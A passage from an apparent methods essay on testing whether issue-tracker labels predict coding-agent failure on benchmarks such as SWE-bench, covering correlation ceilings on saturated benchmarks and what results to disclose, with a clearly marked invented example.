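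Filing date alone seems to matter little. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the success rate of an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no clear trend across issues from early 2024 to early 2025. This is mildly reassuring for comparing old and new issues, but it isn't a test of whether the time an issue stayed open affects success.

### What saturated benchmarks can no longer show

A benchmark becomes less useful for testing a label as agents solve more of it. Suppose one agent attempts each task once and fails a share q of them. Even a perfect label, which ranks every failed task above every solved one, has a rank correlation of only:

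highest possible correlation = √(3 × q × (1 − q))

The highest Spearman correlation a label can have with an agent's pass/fail results is .87 when the agent fails half of the tasks, .69 when it fails 20% and .38 when it fails 5%. The maximum is below 1 because the label ranks every task, while the results only divide them into two groups. A correlation of .2 is therefore a much stronger result on a nearly solved benchmark than on a half-solved one, and the raw correlations aren't comparable. Using many agents or repeated runs helps by dividing the tasks into more groups, as long as they don't all succeed on the same tasks.

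The remaining failures may also be poor evidence of difficulty. An agent that solves 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified fails about 96 tasks, and many of those could be among the roughly 82 that OpenAI's audit found flawed. Older agents' results are still useful for checking whether a label predicted difficulty for those agents.

To test a label on current agents, a tester needs a benchmark with many tasks that those agents still fail. In *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best combination of agent and model solved 49.7%. *CWE-bench* (2026) has 250 security tasks, and its strongest agent would probably fail 66 of them more often than not, according to a Rasch model. Either benchmark would work only if the tester can trace enough of its tasks to issues with a usable history.

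### What to disclose

Anyone who publishes a tracker label should define it precisely enough for somebody else to calculate it, including when the clock starts and stops, how abandoned issues count and what qualifies as a failed attempt. They should also list the agents, their scaffolds and the end dates of their training data, and state how many issues they excluded at each stage and why. They should report every label they tried, because if they test three labels on seven groups of agents, about one of the 21 results will be significant at the 5% level by chance.

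The results themselves can be short. This is an invented example:

*Time to resolution runs from the filing of the earliest linked issue to the merge of the fix. Across 612 issues from 14 repositories, its average rank correlation with agent failure was .11 within repositories (95% interval .03 to .19) and .34 overall. Adding it to patch size, repository size and issue text left the correlation on unseen repositories at .48. Without patch size, adding it raised the correlation from .22 to .25. Issue age and failed attempts produced no measurable improvement. No unsolved issues were tested.*

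The tester should also publish the issue numbers, dates and agent results behind these figures. Other researchers can then check, without rerunning the agents, whether the label works only in the largest repository or only for issues with one kind of history.
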